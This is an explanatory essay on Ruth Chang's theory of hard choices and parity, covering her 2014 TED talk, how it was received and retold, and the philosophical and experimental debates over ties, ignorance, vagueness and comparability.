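# Ruth Chang's account of hard choices and her 2014 TED talk

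## What does the TED talk say, and whom did it reach?

Ruth Chang is an American philosopher who works on value, reasons and choice. Her best-known idea is that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang thinks many choices are hard because the options are on a par. She had defended the idea in academic work since the 1990s, and in May 2014 she presented it to a general audience in a short talk, *How to make hard choices*, at a TED event in New York. TED is an organisation that films talks by invited speakers and posts them online for free.

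After Harvard Law School, Chang worked as an associate on a death penalty case and several product liability and medical malpractice cases, according to the University of Oxford's *Ruth Chang*. She left the law because she came to believe that her corporate client in one of the product liability cases was in the wrong. She then earned a doctorate at Oxford and taught philosophy at Rutgers University in New Jersey for about two decades. Since 2019 she has held Oxford's Chair of Jurisprudence, a post in the philosophy of law. *Chang from Rutgers to Oxford* (2017), on the philosophy news blog Leiter Reports, called the appointment surprising because she did not work in jurisprudence.

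### What counts as a hard choice

Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), an academic paper that sets out the account behind the talk, limits the term to choices that meet three conditions. One option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in other relevant respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. This excludes choices that are hard only because the chooser lacks information or cannot work out which option is best. It also excludes choices that are only psychologically painful, as when someone who must cut off an arm to survive knows what to do but dreads doing it. A big choice can also be easy. In *How to make difficult decisions* (2016), an interview with New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, Chang gives the example of an operation with a 99 percent chance of curing a debilitating condition.

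The word "seems" leaves open that one option really is better and the chooser cannot tell, so in the paper Chang has to argue against that possibility, and she does. In the talk she says flatly that neither option *is* better overall, and she told RNZ that in a hard choice even God would find neither one better. Ignorance then cannot be what makes a choice hard, but only because Chang has defined hard choices that way. The choices that people lose sleep over may not be hard in this strict sense.

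"Better overall" also means little until someone says in what respect. Chang calls that respect the covering consideration. A chocolate donut is tastier than bran cereal but less healthy, and the choice between them can be hard only if both taste and health matter. For two jobs, the covering consideration might be how good each would be as a career for you, which includes pay, interest and time for a family. Chang told RNZ that some people who go back and forth over a decision are really changing their minds about what matters in it.

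Chang rejects trichotomy for values. Trichotomy is the natural assumption that, once the covering consideration is fixed, one of two comparable things must be better than the other, worse, or equally good. Weight works this way, since one suitcase must be heavier than another, lighter, or the same weight.

Two other terms sound alike and mean different things. Options are *incommensurable* when no common unit measures them both. Such a unit could belong to a scale like metres, on which one thing can be twice another, or to a scale like Celsius, on which only the differences have a size. Nobody can say, to take an example from *Hard Choices*, that the intellectual satisfaction of philosophy is 1.18 times as great as the financial security of law. Options are *incomparable* when they stand in no positive relation of value at all with respect to what matters in the choice. Everyday examples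 are harder to find here, partly because philosophers dispute whether there are any. Chang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must either join the Free French or stay at home with his mother. Sartre held that no reasons or values exist before the young man chooses. If so, there is nothing with respect to which one course could be better than the other, or even as good. (Asking whether the number four is tastier than fried eggs is a different sort of failure. That question makes no sense in the first place.)

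Incommensurability, the lack of a common unit of value, cannot be what makes a choice hard, because you can rank options without adding up units. No unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to your well-being, yet the achievement is plainly better for you. Similarly, you may find pie with whipped cream tastier than pie without it and have no idea by how many units. Both choices are easy although the options are incommensurable. Chang's own answer still depends on incommensurability, however. If a single scale of real numbers measured everything that mattered, one option would always be better than, worse than or equal to another, leaving no room for a fourth relation.

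### The talk, step by step

Chang's *Featured Philosopher* (2015) gives the talk in full. She first asks her listeners to think of a hard choice ahead of them, perhaps between two careers, or about whether to have an ailing parent move in. She says they will probably have thought of something momentous, but small choices can be hard too, such as the one between cereal and a donut for breakfast. She means this as encouragement, since people who manage to decide on breakfast can perhaps also decide whether to leave the city for a job in the country.

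Chang then describes how she could not choose between philosophy and law when she left college. She came from a modest immigrant family, and a life of thinking in an armchair seemed extravagant to her. She listed the reasons for and against on a yellow pad and wished that God or Netflix would send her a DVD of her two possible careers. She took the safer option and became a lawyer, but it did not suit her. She now thinks her wish rested on the mistaken assumption that one career was better and she was too ignorant to see which. A choice can stay hard, she says, even when you know every fact about both lives.

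Chang gives two reasons to think that the options in a hard choice are not equally good, even though neither is better. First, if they were equally good, one might as well flip a coin, which seems a poor way to pick a career or a spouse. Second, according to the small improvement argument, improving one of two equally good options would make it better than the other. Chang imagines someone torn between investment banking and graphic art. If the bank adds 500 dollars a month to its offer, the banking job may still not be better than the artist's job. She also denies that comparison is impossible, since people weigh the merits of jobs against each other all the time.

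Chang traces this puzzle to the habit of treating values like weights. Real numbers can represent weights, and for any two real numbers, the first is greater than, less than or equal to the second. She sees no reason to think that numbers can represent justice, beauty or the love of a partner, or that comparing such values can have only three possible results. A fourth possibility is that two options are on a par, which she describes as being in the same league of value but differing greatly in the kind of value.

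Roughly the last third of the talk is about what to do when facing a hard choice. If every choice had a best option, reasons would dictate everything down to the colour of one's socks. When options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies do not settle the matter, and a person can create a new reason by committing to one of the options. Chang says this is how someone becomes the author of their own life. She calls people who never do it drifters, and says she was one as a young lawyer.

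The talk makes two claims, and a listener could accept either without the other. The first, about value, is that there is a fourth way for options to compare. The second, about the will, is that people can give themselves reasons by committing. Most people who have retold the talk have found the second claim easier to pass on.

### The audience

TED released the talk in June 2014. *Ruth Chang* (2014), a profile by the American Philosophical Association's Committee on the Status of Women dated 8 July, reported over a million views in the first two weeks. Later that year, Rutgers University reported 2.1 million in *Ruth Chang's TED talk, 'How to Make Hard Choices,' draws 2.1 million*, and by January 2015 the count had passed 2.8 million. TED's own page showed 9,725,975 views in a copy from 17 May 2024, an average of roughly 740,000 a year from January 2015 to May 2024.

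More recent figures are vaguer. IAI's *Ruth Chang*, a speaker page from the Institute of Art and Ideas in Britain, gave "over ten million" in both July 2024 and August 2026, so the number is best read as a minimum. Old counts also remain in use. HowTheLightGetsIn's *Hard choices are precious opportunities to become the distinctive people that we*, a festival biography, gives the talk one and a half million views but describes Chang as an Oxford professor, which she became only years after the talk had passed that number.

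These figures count plays across many outlets. Tubefilter's *TED Talks Gets 500 Million Views in 5 Years* (2011) found that YouTube accounted for only 14 percent of TED's total at the time, with the rest coming from TED's website, iTunes, Hulu and other services. One person can account for several plays, and the total doesn't show how many viewers watched to the end. Chang does not introduce the fourth relation, parity, until more than halfway through, so a viewer who left early would have heard that hard choices have no best option but nothing about parity. The counts also don't show whether anyone went on to choose differently.

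Viewers' letters are somewhat better evidence, at least of what people wanted from the talk. Rutgers University mentions students who could not settle on a major, lovers who could not decide whom to marry, and celebrities seeking advice on their philanthropy. Chang's replies were mostly cautious, but she made an exception for a woman who had qualms about leaving an abusive husband and told her outright to leave. By Chang's definition, that was never a hard choice, however painful, because one option was clearly better. Chang has also lectured to or consulted for institutions including the US Navy, the CIA and the World Bank.

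### What others passed on

Chang was the first to shorten her account. In *Resolving to Create a New You*, published in the New York Times on 3 January 2015, a textbook editor named Eve has to decide whether to leave Boston for a better job on the West Coast. Chang keeps the idea of parity, the advice to commit, and the contrast between goodness and measurable quantities, in this case distances. She drops the small improvement argument, so she tells readers that options on a par are not equally good without giving them a reason to believe it. She also adds a limit on commitment that was not in the talk: nobody should commit to being a murderer, because that is not on a par with being a good person.

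Two NPR programmes summarised the talk and kept different parts of it. *Ruth Chang* (2017), for the TED Radio Hour in March 2017, reduced it to the idea that one choice isn't always better than the other and that realising this makes deciding easier. It left out the fourth relation and the creation of reasons. Keane (2021), in *Life Kit*, kept much more, including the difference between big and hard choices, the small improvement argument and commitment, but omitted drifting and the claim that values are unlike weights. Keane also turned the argument into a test for listeners: if a slightly higher salary does not settle the matter, the listener has a "certified hard decision". That conclusion is too quick, because someone who merely could not tell which job was better might well get the same result.

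Teachers have used the talk both as an argument to assess and as a source of encouragement. BMCC OpenLab's *How To Make Hard Choices by Ruth Chang /TED Talk* (2019), from a community college in New York, asks students what argument Chang is making and whether it convinces them. OERu's *How to make hard choices*, part of an open online course, asks for one "take-home message". A student summary, BMCC OpenLab's *Conversation 5* (2023), suggests that students tend to retain the themes of conflicting values and identities, agency and taking responsibility for one's path. It does not mention parity.

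Medical ethicists have worked from the academic papers and kept more of the theory. Brown, of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, covers the explanations that Chang rejects in the 2017 paper, then parity and commitment, and applies them to decisions such as whether to keep a gravely ill child on life support. The small improvement argument is missing here too. Brown, who admits that parity is "quite tricky to parse", also says that comparing two friends trait by trait does not yield an all-things-considered comparison. That is closer to incomparability than to parity, since for Chang "on a par" *is* the all-things-considered comparison. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* uses only her idea of commitment. A physician who has to ration time between two patients, Anna and Ben, could commit to equality and so find a reason to treat Ben. Here commitment is a remedy for an indeterminate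 principle, although Chang does not think indeterminacy explains why choices are hard. Chang also speaks mostly of people who create reasons for themselves and live with the result, whereas in this case the physician commits and Anna goes without treatment.

Chang herself gives the most recent retelling in Boag's *Making hard choices*, an interview in the magazine New Philosopher posted on 8 October 2026. She keeps parity and commitment, and makes the point about ignorance more vividly than the DVD did by saying that an all-knowing god, "or AI", would still find a hard choice hard. *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, a paper from March 2026, likewise allows that a person may face a hard choice after an AI system has supplied the relevant information. Chang no longer reproaches drifters. She now says that people drift because they are not yet able to commit, and that her own drift into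 law put her in a position to commit to philosophy. She gave a less heroic account in 2021, beginning her answer with "Inertia" when University College, Oxford's *Profile* asked how she became an academic.

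## Could the difficulty be a tie, ignorance or vagueness?

Most of the retellings left out the small improvement argument, although it is Chang's main reason for denying that a hard choice is a tie. It is a strong argument against ties, but two other explanations are harder to rule out. One is ignorance, where one option is better but the chooser cannot tell which. The other is vagueness, where "better" may not have a precise enough meaning to apply to one option and not the other.

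### The argument and its history

For the talk's choice between banking and graphic art, with goodness as a career as the covering consideration, the argument has three premises:

1. The banking job is neither better nor worse than the artist's job.
2. The banking job with an extra 500 dollars a month is better than the banking job without it.
3. The banking job with an extra 500 dollars a month is not better than the artist's job.

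Suppose the two original jobs were equally good. Then anything better than one would also be better than the other. The better-paid banking job is better than the original banking job, so it would also be better than the artist's job, which contradicts premise 3. The two original jobs are therefore not equally good. Premise 1 rules out "better" and "worse", so none of the three usual relations holds. *Hard Choices* calls the principle behind the argument against equality the Substitutability of Equality: if two things are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect. The principle is hard to deny, and the serious disputes are about premises 1 and 3.

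The covering consideration must stay the same throughout. Adding a beach holiday to a painting makes a nicer package but not a more beautiful painting. Chang complains that earlier versions of the argument tended to count any attractive extra as an improvement. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) also considers the objection that higher pay makes a legal career better only *as a legal career*. She answers by comparing two legal careers, one in public interest law and one in corporate law, and raising the pay of the first.

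Chang traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 described someone who prefers neither of two options and still prefers neither after one gains a further value, such as justice. The statistician Leonard Savage had used related premises in 1954 to distinguish preference from indifference. Joseph Raz used the argument in 1986, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to conflicting moral requirements in 1988. De Sousa, Raz and Sinnott-Armstrong all concluded that the options were incomparable. Chang concludes only that none of the three usual relations holds, and she needs a separate argument to show that the options can still be compared.

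### A worked example

Suppose the artist's job scores 3 for money and 8 for creativity, while the banking job scores 8 for money and 3 for creativity. The raise lifts the bank's money score to 8.5. Only money and creativity matter, and their weights add up to 1.

| Weight of money | Artist's job | Banking job | Banking job with raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
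| 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

If money has a weight of exactly 0.5 and the chooser knows it, the jobs tie at 5.5 and the raise breaks the tie. Someone who still cannot rank the jobs after the raise does not face a known tie.

Suppose the true weight is 0.4, but the chooser knows only that it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The artist's job is better, scoring 6.0 against the banking job's 5.0 before the raise and 5.2 after it. The chooser can't tell this, because at a weight of 0.6 the banking job would score higher in both cases. They can still be sure that the raise improves the banking job, since it does so at every weight in the range. The chooser therefore has the same reactions that the argument starts from, even though the artist's job is better.

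The chooser's reactions would also be the same if no fact determined the weight within that range, just as no fact determines how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald. Some permissible weights make the bank job better and others make the artist's job better, both before and after the raise.

So the pattern rules out a tie that the chooser can recognise (an unrecognised tie would be another case of ignorance), but it does not establish parity. According to premises 1 and 3, the bank *is not* better, whereas a chooser in these examples merely *does not judge* that it is. Premise 1 may be false if the chooser is ignorant, and is neither true nor false if the weight is vague. Chang therefore has to show that people are sometimes entitled to judge that one option is not better than the other.

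### Do people make these judgements?

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, ran the first experiments on the argument, using paid participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as an artist. They could answer that law was better, worse, or neither better nor worse, and 42 chose "neither". When the law career came with two extra holidays, 33 of the 42 still answered "neither". Of those 33, 20 said that law with the extra holidays was better than law without them. About a fifth of the original group therefore gave all three answers the argument needs.

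Another 97 people compared careers at two law firms. Of those who had ranked neither firm higher, 85 percent preferred the one with extra holidays once these were added, compared with 21 percent when the choice was between law and art. A second study, on going out with friends or doing sports, gave similar results. Of 105 people, 41 preferred neither activity, and about 60 percent of those 41 still preferred neither when an extra dollar was added to one. Of those who still preferred neither, 71 percent thought an option with the dollar was better than the same option without it. That share was significantly above chance, but the corresponding 61 percent for careers was not.

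The gap between the law firms and the careers is good evidence that people do not treat hard choices as ties. It is weaker evidence against ignorance, because the questionnaire had no answer for "I can't tell", and someone who couldn't tell would probably have picked "neither". Messerli and Reuter reply that people know well what sports and evenings with friends are like. They add that if two options were merely too close to call, the incentive should have helped more people see a difference.

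That second reply works only if the uncertainty is small. In the worked example it is large, because the raise would have to be worth more than 2.5 points, five times its actual value, for the bank to come out ahead at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. A third experiment, which Messerli and Reuter meant mainly as a test of incomparability, suggests that real choices can be like this. It included 71 people who ranked neither law nor architecture higher. On average, they wanted about nine extra days of holiday before they would choose the career that offered them, so an offer of two extra days would have revealed little. Needing such a large improvement is also consistent with parity, so the experiment doesn't distinguish parity from ignorance.

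### Chang's replies on ignorance

Chang's best example against ignorance is one where the chooser's own judgement settles how the options compare. You are offered lemon sorbet or apple pie, and all that counts is which tastes better to you right now. You try both and find neither tastier. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but still not tastier than the sorbet. Chang says you have *first-personal authority* here, meaning that the desserts compare as you judge they do, within a margin of error. In case one dollop of cream is too small an improvement to exceed that margin, she adds a second dollop and a pinch of cinnamon.

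The extra cream ensures only that the improved pie is better than the plain pie, which is premise 2. The sceptic doubted your comparison of pie with sorbet, where your error could be much larger than any error about pie with and without cream. The reply therefore depends on your authority over the harder comparison, between pie and sorbet.

Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, suggested to Chang that even this authority might fail, because the memory of one drink fades while you taste the next, as he had noticed with whiskies. Chang switched her example to two dresses, which you can see side by side. She also argued that a sceptic who accepts that you have all the relevant information must say that it is impossible in principle to know which drink tastes better to you. She finds that hard to believe, and it is hard to believe about a cup of coffee and a cup of tea.

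For decisions about more than taste, Chang relies on *practical certainty*, which means being confident enough to act, given what is at stake. Being fairly sure that you turned off the kitchen lights is enough to skip going home to check, but you need to be far more confident that you didn't leave an infant in a parked car. Chang thinks people can be practically certain that neither of two careers is better and that the two are not equally good. But she says that practical certainty becomes harder to reach as the stakes rise, and careers and marriages are among the choices with the highest stakes.

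Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, is more tentative. She calls her grounds for doubting the ignorance account "by no means conclusive" and invites unpersuaded readers to grant her the point for the sake of argument. She also argues that if we could never reach practical certainty about a hard choice, we might as well flip a coin instead of agonising over it as we do. This does not follow, because careful thought might narrow the possible weight of money from 0.2–0.8 to 0.4–0.6, which would settle many choices between jobs even if it left this one open.

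Her example of an appointments committee is more persuasive. The members compare two philosophers, Aye and Bea, on the talent shown in their writings so far. They read everything, argue about it, collect opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang says they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one is better. Anyone who attributes the difficulty to ignorance has to explain why careful people regularly get such judgements wrong. Perhaps the members mistake "we cannot rank them" for "neither ranks higher". Chang considers a similar explanation and replies that it does not match how the judgement seems to those who make it. But a tired committee probably could not reliably tell the two apart.

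### The defenders of ignorance

*Hard Choices* describes ignorance as perhaps the most widely accepted explanation of hard choices, but few philosophers have defended it at length. Donald Regan raised it against Raz in 1989. In *Parity versus Ignorance*, Schulz (2023) defends a strong version, in which one of the three usual relations always holds but the chooser is *irresolvably* ignorant of which. He argues that this explains the structure of hard choices better than the rival accounts.

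If Schulz is right, more research into the two careers may not help, because you could know all about the pay, the hours and the daily work of both and still not know how much each of these factors should count. The ignorance account is then consistent with Chang's remark in the talk that a choice can stay hard even when you know every fact about both lives.

Another, more ordinary source of ignorance is that some choices change the person who makes them, so you may be unable to know beforehand what the resulting life will be worth to you. Philosophers call such experiences transformative. Asking people who have made the same choice, or breaking the new life down into more familiar parts, sometimes helps. But these methods may well fail for a choice between two careers, Chang's favourite example.

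### From desserts to careers

The dessert example, if it works, refutes trichotomy as a general claim about value, since one counterexample is enough. It does not show that any choice between careers is also a counterexample. Chang extrapolates, arguing that once we accept that some choices are hard because of how the options relate, we should be open to the same explanation elsewhere. In 2002 she acknowledged that a sceptic could accept her view about coffee and tea but reject it for everything of interest. In 2012 she said that cases of first-personal authority were at best "exceptions to what may be the rule".

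The sceptic has a principled reason for accepting the dessert example without extending it to careers. The dessert example was convincing because your own judgement settled the question, but a career also involves other people's well-being and years that you have not lived yet. Chang's intermediate example, a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, has some of the same trouble, because you would have to predict how a year of headaches would feel, whereas you can taste two desserts before choosing.

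In follow-up experiments, Reuter and Messerli (2017, *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*) had people name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, then offered a 5 percent discount on one. They counted a choice as hard if the discount did not settle it. To test premise 2, they also asked whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. Among people whose choice was hard, only 6 of 21 said yes for drinks, 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses. When other participants were asked only this question, between 85 and 91 percent preferred the discount.

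Reuter and Messerli suspect that people who had just dismissed the discount as too small to matter went on ignoring it. They also found some sign that the importance of the choice affects people's answers. When people chose between two countries to live in, with an incentive of a dollar a week, 13 of 39 accepted premise 2 for a stay of one year and 22 of 42 for a stay of 25 years, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

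These results do not refute the sorbet example, because whipped cream improves a pie, whereas a discount does not make a drink taste better. But they are awkward for Chang, because people made the judgements she needs more often about courses of study than about drinks, even though they have the most authority over the answer when judging drinks.

### Vagueness

Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair of options. Given two very different careers, a large enough raise would make the first better than the second, and a large enough pay cut would make it worse. Chang finds it plausible that, for at least some such pairs, a single dollar could never turn "worse" into "better". If so, there must be some salary at which the first career is neither better nor worse. The two cannot be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents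 more would make the first career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a dollar would turn "worse" into "better".

Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing grain after grain eventually does, because "heap" is vague. Chang denies that her argument has quite the same form but accepts that vagueness might still make it seem valid. Nicolas Espinoza pressed this objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008), holding that we cannot use the argument to distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as".

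The best-known case for vagueness is John Broome's, from 1997. Piggins and Salles (2007) explain his set-up with two candidates for an academic job. Everything about candidate B is fixed, as is the quality of A's research, and only A's teaching varies. A is better if A teaches superbly, and B is better if A teaches terribly. For a range of teaching quality in between, neither seems better, and slightly better teaching does not change that.

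Broome argued that this whole zone is vague, consisting of borderline cases with no middle where it is plainly false that either candidate is better. Suppose there were such a middle. The upper edge of the zone is surely blurred, so at some levels of teaching it would be neither true nor false that A is better, but still false that B is. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if the claim for A is not false and the claim for B is, then A *is* better. A would therefore be better at those levels, and the zone would have a sharp edge, which nobody believes.

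The argument depends heavily on this principle, which *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) rejects as dubious. Broome returned to the subject in *Incommensurateness is vagueness* and called two of his three arguments inconclusive. The vagueness view still has many supporters. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, a chapter in the same book, Chang says that most people who write on hard cases favour some form of indeterminacy.

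Chang's main objection is that people may settle a vague question arbitrarily, but not a hard choice. Suppose Jack and Jill each have to put Herbert, who is borderline bald, in a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald". Jack picks one pile and Jill the other. They have no real disagreement, and either might as well have flipped a coin. If they instead give different answers about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they do disagree, and each can give reasons. Declaring Mozart more creative leaves the question open, and Chang calls what is left over "resolutional remainder".

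Defenders of vagueness have replied that an arbitrary answer about which career is better feels wrong because so much is at stake, or because other sensible people might answer differently. Chang responds with the example of a teacher who has to judge which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. Almost nothing is at stake, yet declaring Timmy's painting more beautiful than Tommy's does not make it so. She adds that if arbitrary decisions cannot settle vagueness about values, its defenders are describing a new phenomenon and should explain it. That demand is fair, but the example will persuade only readers who already think there is something further to find out about the paintings, and a defender of vagueness may not think so.

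Many people are willing to flip a coin over a hard choice. Among Reuter and Messerli's participants with a hard choice, 11 of 21 thought a coin toss was an appropriate way to choose a drink, 11 of 14 an event, and 15 of 29 a course of study. The shares were about the same among people whose choice the discount had settled. The importance of the choice made more difference. For a year abroad, 62 of 83 people accepted a coin toss, but only 39 of 78 did for 25 years. These results weaken the talk's quick argument that hard choices cannot be ties because nobody should flip a coin over them. They do less damage to the objection about Mozart and Michelangelo, because using a coin to choose an option is different from using it to judge which option is better.

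Chang's other objection concerns a series of choices. Suppose you declare interior design a better career than banking and choose it. You then get an offer of the same banking job without its year-end bonus. The comparison is hard again, so this time you declare banking better and switch. Each step seemed permissible, but you now have a worse job than one you could have had. The vagueness account would rule this out. If you resolve the vagueness by fixing how much money matters, and design is then better than banking with the bonus, design must also be better than banking without it. Chang thinks hard cases have no such restriction, but a rule that stops people from trading down looks more like an advantage of the vagueness account.

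## Why does Chang say the options can still be compared?

Even if the small improvement argument rules out all three usual relations, Chang still has to show that the options are comparable. She barely argues for this in the talk, where she says that we are weighing two jobs, not the number nine and a plate of fried eggs.

In her academic papers, however, Chang does not count a number and a plate of eggs as incomparable. *Hard Choices* calls such pairs *noncomparable*, since tastiness does not apply to numbers. Two jobs are different because either could be a good or a bad career, and people who call jobs incomparable don't deny this. The fact that people often weigh jobs against each other doesn't show that jobs are comparable either, because weighing is an attempt to compare and can fail.

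### What "comparable" means

Many philosophers define two things as incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. This rules out parity by definition. In 2002, Chang replied by imagining "dichotomists", who recognise only "better" and "worse" and therefore call two equally good things incomparable. They seem to have overlooked a third relation, equality, rather than just given "incomparable" an unusual meaning. The rest of us may likewise have overlooked a fourth.

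On Chang's own definition, two things are comparable if some positive value relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they compare and not only how they don't. She draws an analogy with colour, where "it is red" gives a thing's colour but "it is not red" only rules one out. So Chang has to show that a positive relation can hold between two careers even when neither is better and they are not equally good.

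### From a bad sculptor to Michelangelo

Chang argues for this directly in her 2002 paper. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor who is obviously less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Next she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in one respect, that starts with Talentlessi and ends with Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that such a small change could ever turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If it never does, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

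Chang accepts that a small change can sometimes make incomparable options comparable. Suppose nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that one outcome is better than another only if someone gains and nobody loses. An outcome that gives you 10 and me 9 is then incomparable with one that gives you 9 and me 10. But if the second outcome gave us both 10, it would be better than the first. Chang therefore limits her argument to cases where we can balance the relevant respects against each other, and says we must examine each hard case separately. This is a large concession. People who think two careers are incomparable usually think so because they doubt that anyone can fully balance pay against creativity.

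The argument also resembles the puzzle of the heap. Someone could reply that comparability fades gradually along the series, so that no single step ends it. Chang answers that comparability, unlike baldness, does not seem to come in degrees, but she does not treat this as decisive.

### Choosing, picking and plumping

Chang's other argument, in the 2012 paper, is about what people do when they choose. She calls its aim "wholly negative". She attacks the view that hard choices are hard because the options are incomparable, but does not argue for parity there.

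Chang's argument rests on comparativism, the view that a choice is justified by how the options compare on what matters in that choice. On this view, if the options are not comparable, nothing can justify choosing either. The chooser does not have to make the comparison, but the options must be comparable. Comparing does not always mean weighing, since one reason can also cancel or trump another.

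Chang then matches each relation of value to a response. If one career is better for you, you have most reason to choose it, and so you should. If two careers are equally good, you have sufficient reason to choose either and may *pick* one, to use a term from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. Picking is arbitrary, but you still act on some consideration in the option's favour. If the careers are incomparable, you have neither most reason nor sufficient reason to choose either, and you can only *plump* for one, which means going for it for no reason. Plumping is neither justified nor unjustified, because it falls outside rational agency.

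Chang gives three reasons for thinking that people don't choose careers or spouses by plumping. First, someone who chooses law over writing novels can usually say why, for example that they need the financial security. Second, many of the most important decisions in life are hard, and so perhaps are some small ones about desserts and hair, so if people plumped in hard choices, much of human life would lie outside reason. Third, it is unclear what plumping could be. It is not a reflex, like grabbing a branch as you fall off a cliff, and it differs from throwing a computer across the room in frustration because you can plump without being in the grip of an emotion. Taking the long way home for no particular reason seems closer, but that is an intentional action, and Chang holds that practical reason governs all intentional actions.

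Chang's doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), held that no bearers of value are incomparable. She was less categorical in *the existentialist of hard choices*, an interview with Marshall for 3:AM Magazine. There she suggested that Sophie, the fictional mother who has to decide which of her children to save from the Nazi gas chambers, may have had to plump.

Someone who agrees with Sartre can accept that hard choices lie outside reason. The point about financial security is also weaker than it seems, because needing security is a reason to choose law whether or not law can be compared with writing novels. If the two careers were equally good, Chang would let you pick law for that reason. She has to explain why you could not do the same if they were incomparable, and her explanation is comparativism itself.

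### Raz's banana and pear

Raz rejects comparativism. He starts from what he calls the "basic belief". *beyond rationalism how reasons explain action* (Bridges, 2023) explains this as the belief that people normally have more than one option that their reasons support, none more strongly than the rest. Exact ties are too rare to account for this. On Chang's reconstruction, Raz concludes that options are often incomparable, and that each is then "rationally eligible", meaning you have sufficient reason to choose it. Suppose a banana and a pear are incomparable as desserts. Raz says you may do what you want. If you want the banana, you should have it, and taking the pear would even be irrational.

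Chang asks how wanting the banana can make this difference, since Raz argues elsewhere that wanting something is not a reason to have it. If the reason is what you want about the banana, its cool creaminess, then Raz is counting the creaminess twice, because it already counted when you compared the two fruits. In *Hard Choices*, where you want the pear instead, Chang asks why you should count your wanting the pear twice but not the banana's potassium. If wanting the banana is not a reason but something more like an intention to have it, then incomparable options call for the same response as equally good ones. Chang thinks two such different relations should differ in practice.

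Her deeper objection is that Raz treats practical reason like the law. Brushing your teeth is legal simply because no law forbids it. But practical reason, unlike the law, governs every intentional action, so Chang infers that the mere absence of an objection never justifies a choice. She presents the comparison with law as an unstated assumption in Raz's writings.

A follower of Raz can do without that assumption. No *legal* reason favours brushing your teeth, but there are reasons to choose the banana, such as its creaminess. The follower can therefore say that a choice is justified if there is a reason for it and no stronger overall reason against it. Chang acknowledges in a footnote to *Hard Choices* that Raz can be read this way. She replies that being "not worse" makes an option rational to choose only when that is the result of a comparison, not when comparison has failed. This reply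 assumes comparativism, the premise in dispute.

The follower can also deny that each relation between the options has its own distinct response. There is no obvious problem with being allowed to take either option both when they are equally good and when they are incomparable. The charge of double counting is also awkward for Chang, because she thinks someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy gains a new reason with the same content as one they have already weighed. She answers that the two reasons have different sources.

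Even if the 2012 argument succeeds, it shows only that the options in hard choices are comparable, which people who think ignorance makes these choices hard already believe. To show that there is a fourth relation, Chang has to add the small improvement argument.

### A difference that favours neither side

*Hard Choices* defines parity in terms of the difference in value between two things. If there is no difference, not even a difference of zero, the things are incomparable. If there is one, it may favour one thing or neither, and its size may be zero or greater. Differences can be compared in size without units. For example, lemon sorbet differs more in tastiness from mud than from pineapple sorbet, although nobody can say how many times more.

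| How A compares with B | Does the difference favour a side? | Is the difference zero? | Example, for tastiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes, A | No | Lemon sorbet and mud |
| Worse | Yes, B | No | Mud and lemon sorbet |
| Equally good | No | Yes | Lemon sorbet and itself |
| On a par | No | No | Lemon sorbet and apple pie |

The paper also explains the talk's idea of options that are in the same league but very different in kind, using the word "neighbourhood" instead of "league". A thimbleful of sorbet is plainly worse than a generous slice of pie, so they are not in the same neighbourhood, but a good-sized bowl of sorbet and a regular slice of pie are. The sorbet is tart and refreshing and the pie is sweet and comforting, so Chang finds it plausible that the difference between them is not zero.

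Chang compares neighbourhoods to grades. Two student papers may both get a B, one because it is original but poorly developed, the other because it is well written but only repeats what was said in class. She admits that one of them might still be the better paper. In that case, she says, the neighbourhood was too broad, and finer grades such as B plus and B minus may be needed. But if we have to keep refining the neighbourhoods until neither paper is better, saying that the papers are in the same neighbourhood only repeats that the difference favours neither side, and gives us no independent way to check this.

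Parity also has a different logic from the usual relations:

- It is *symmetric*. If the sorbet is on a par with the pie, the pie is on a par with the sorbet. "Better than" does not work like this.
- It is *irreflexive*. Nothing is on a par with itself, whereas everything is exactly as good as itself.
- It is *nontransitive*. Pie with whipped cream can be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, even though pie with cream is better than plain pie.

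Because parity is nontransitive, two options can each be on a par with a third but not with each other. Neighbourhoods of value must therefore overlap, unlike grades. It also follows that one career can pay better than another, be on a par with it in every other respect, and still not be better overall.

### Does parity differ from incomparability?

Chang rejects the view that numbers measure value, which would imply that a difference favouring neither side must be zero. A map may be a better model, since two towns can be equally far north and still be fifty kilometres apart. A sceptic could reply that the towns are apart only because one is further east, and that the difference in how far north they are is still zero. Similarly, sorbet and pie differ greatly in taste, but it does not follow that they differ in *tastiness*. Chang answers that pleasure has qualities as well as quantities,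 and that both help determine how pleasurable something is. This is plausible, but Raz could agree and still call the two desserts incomparable.

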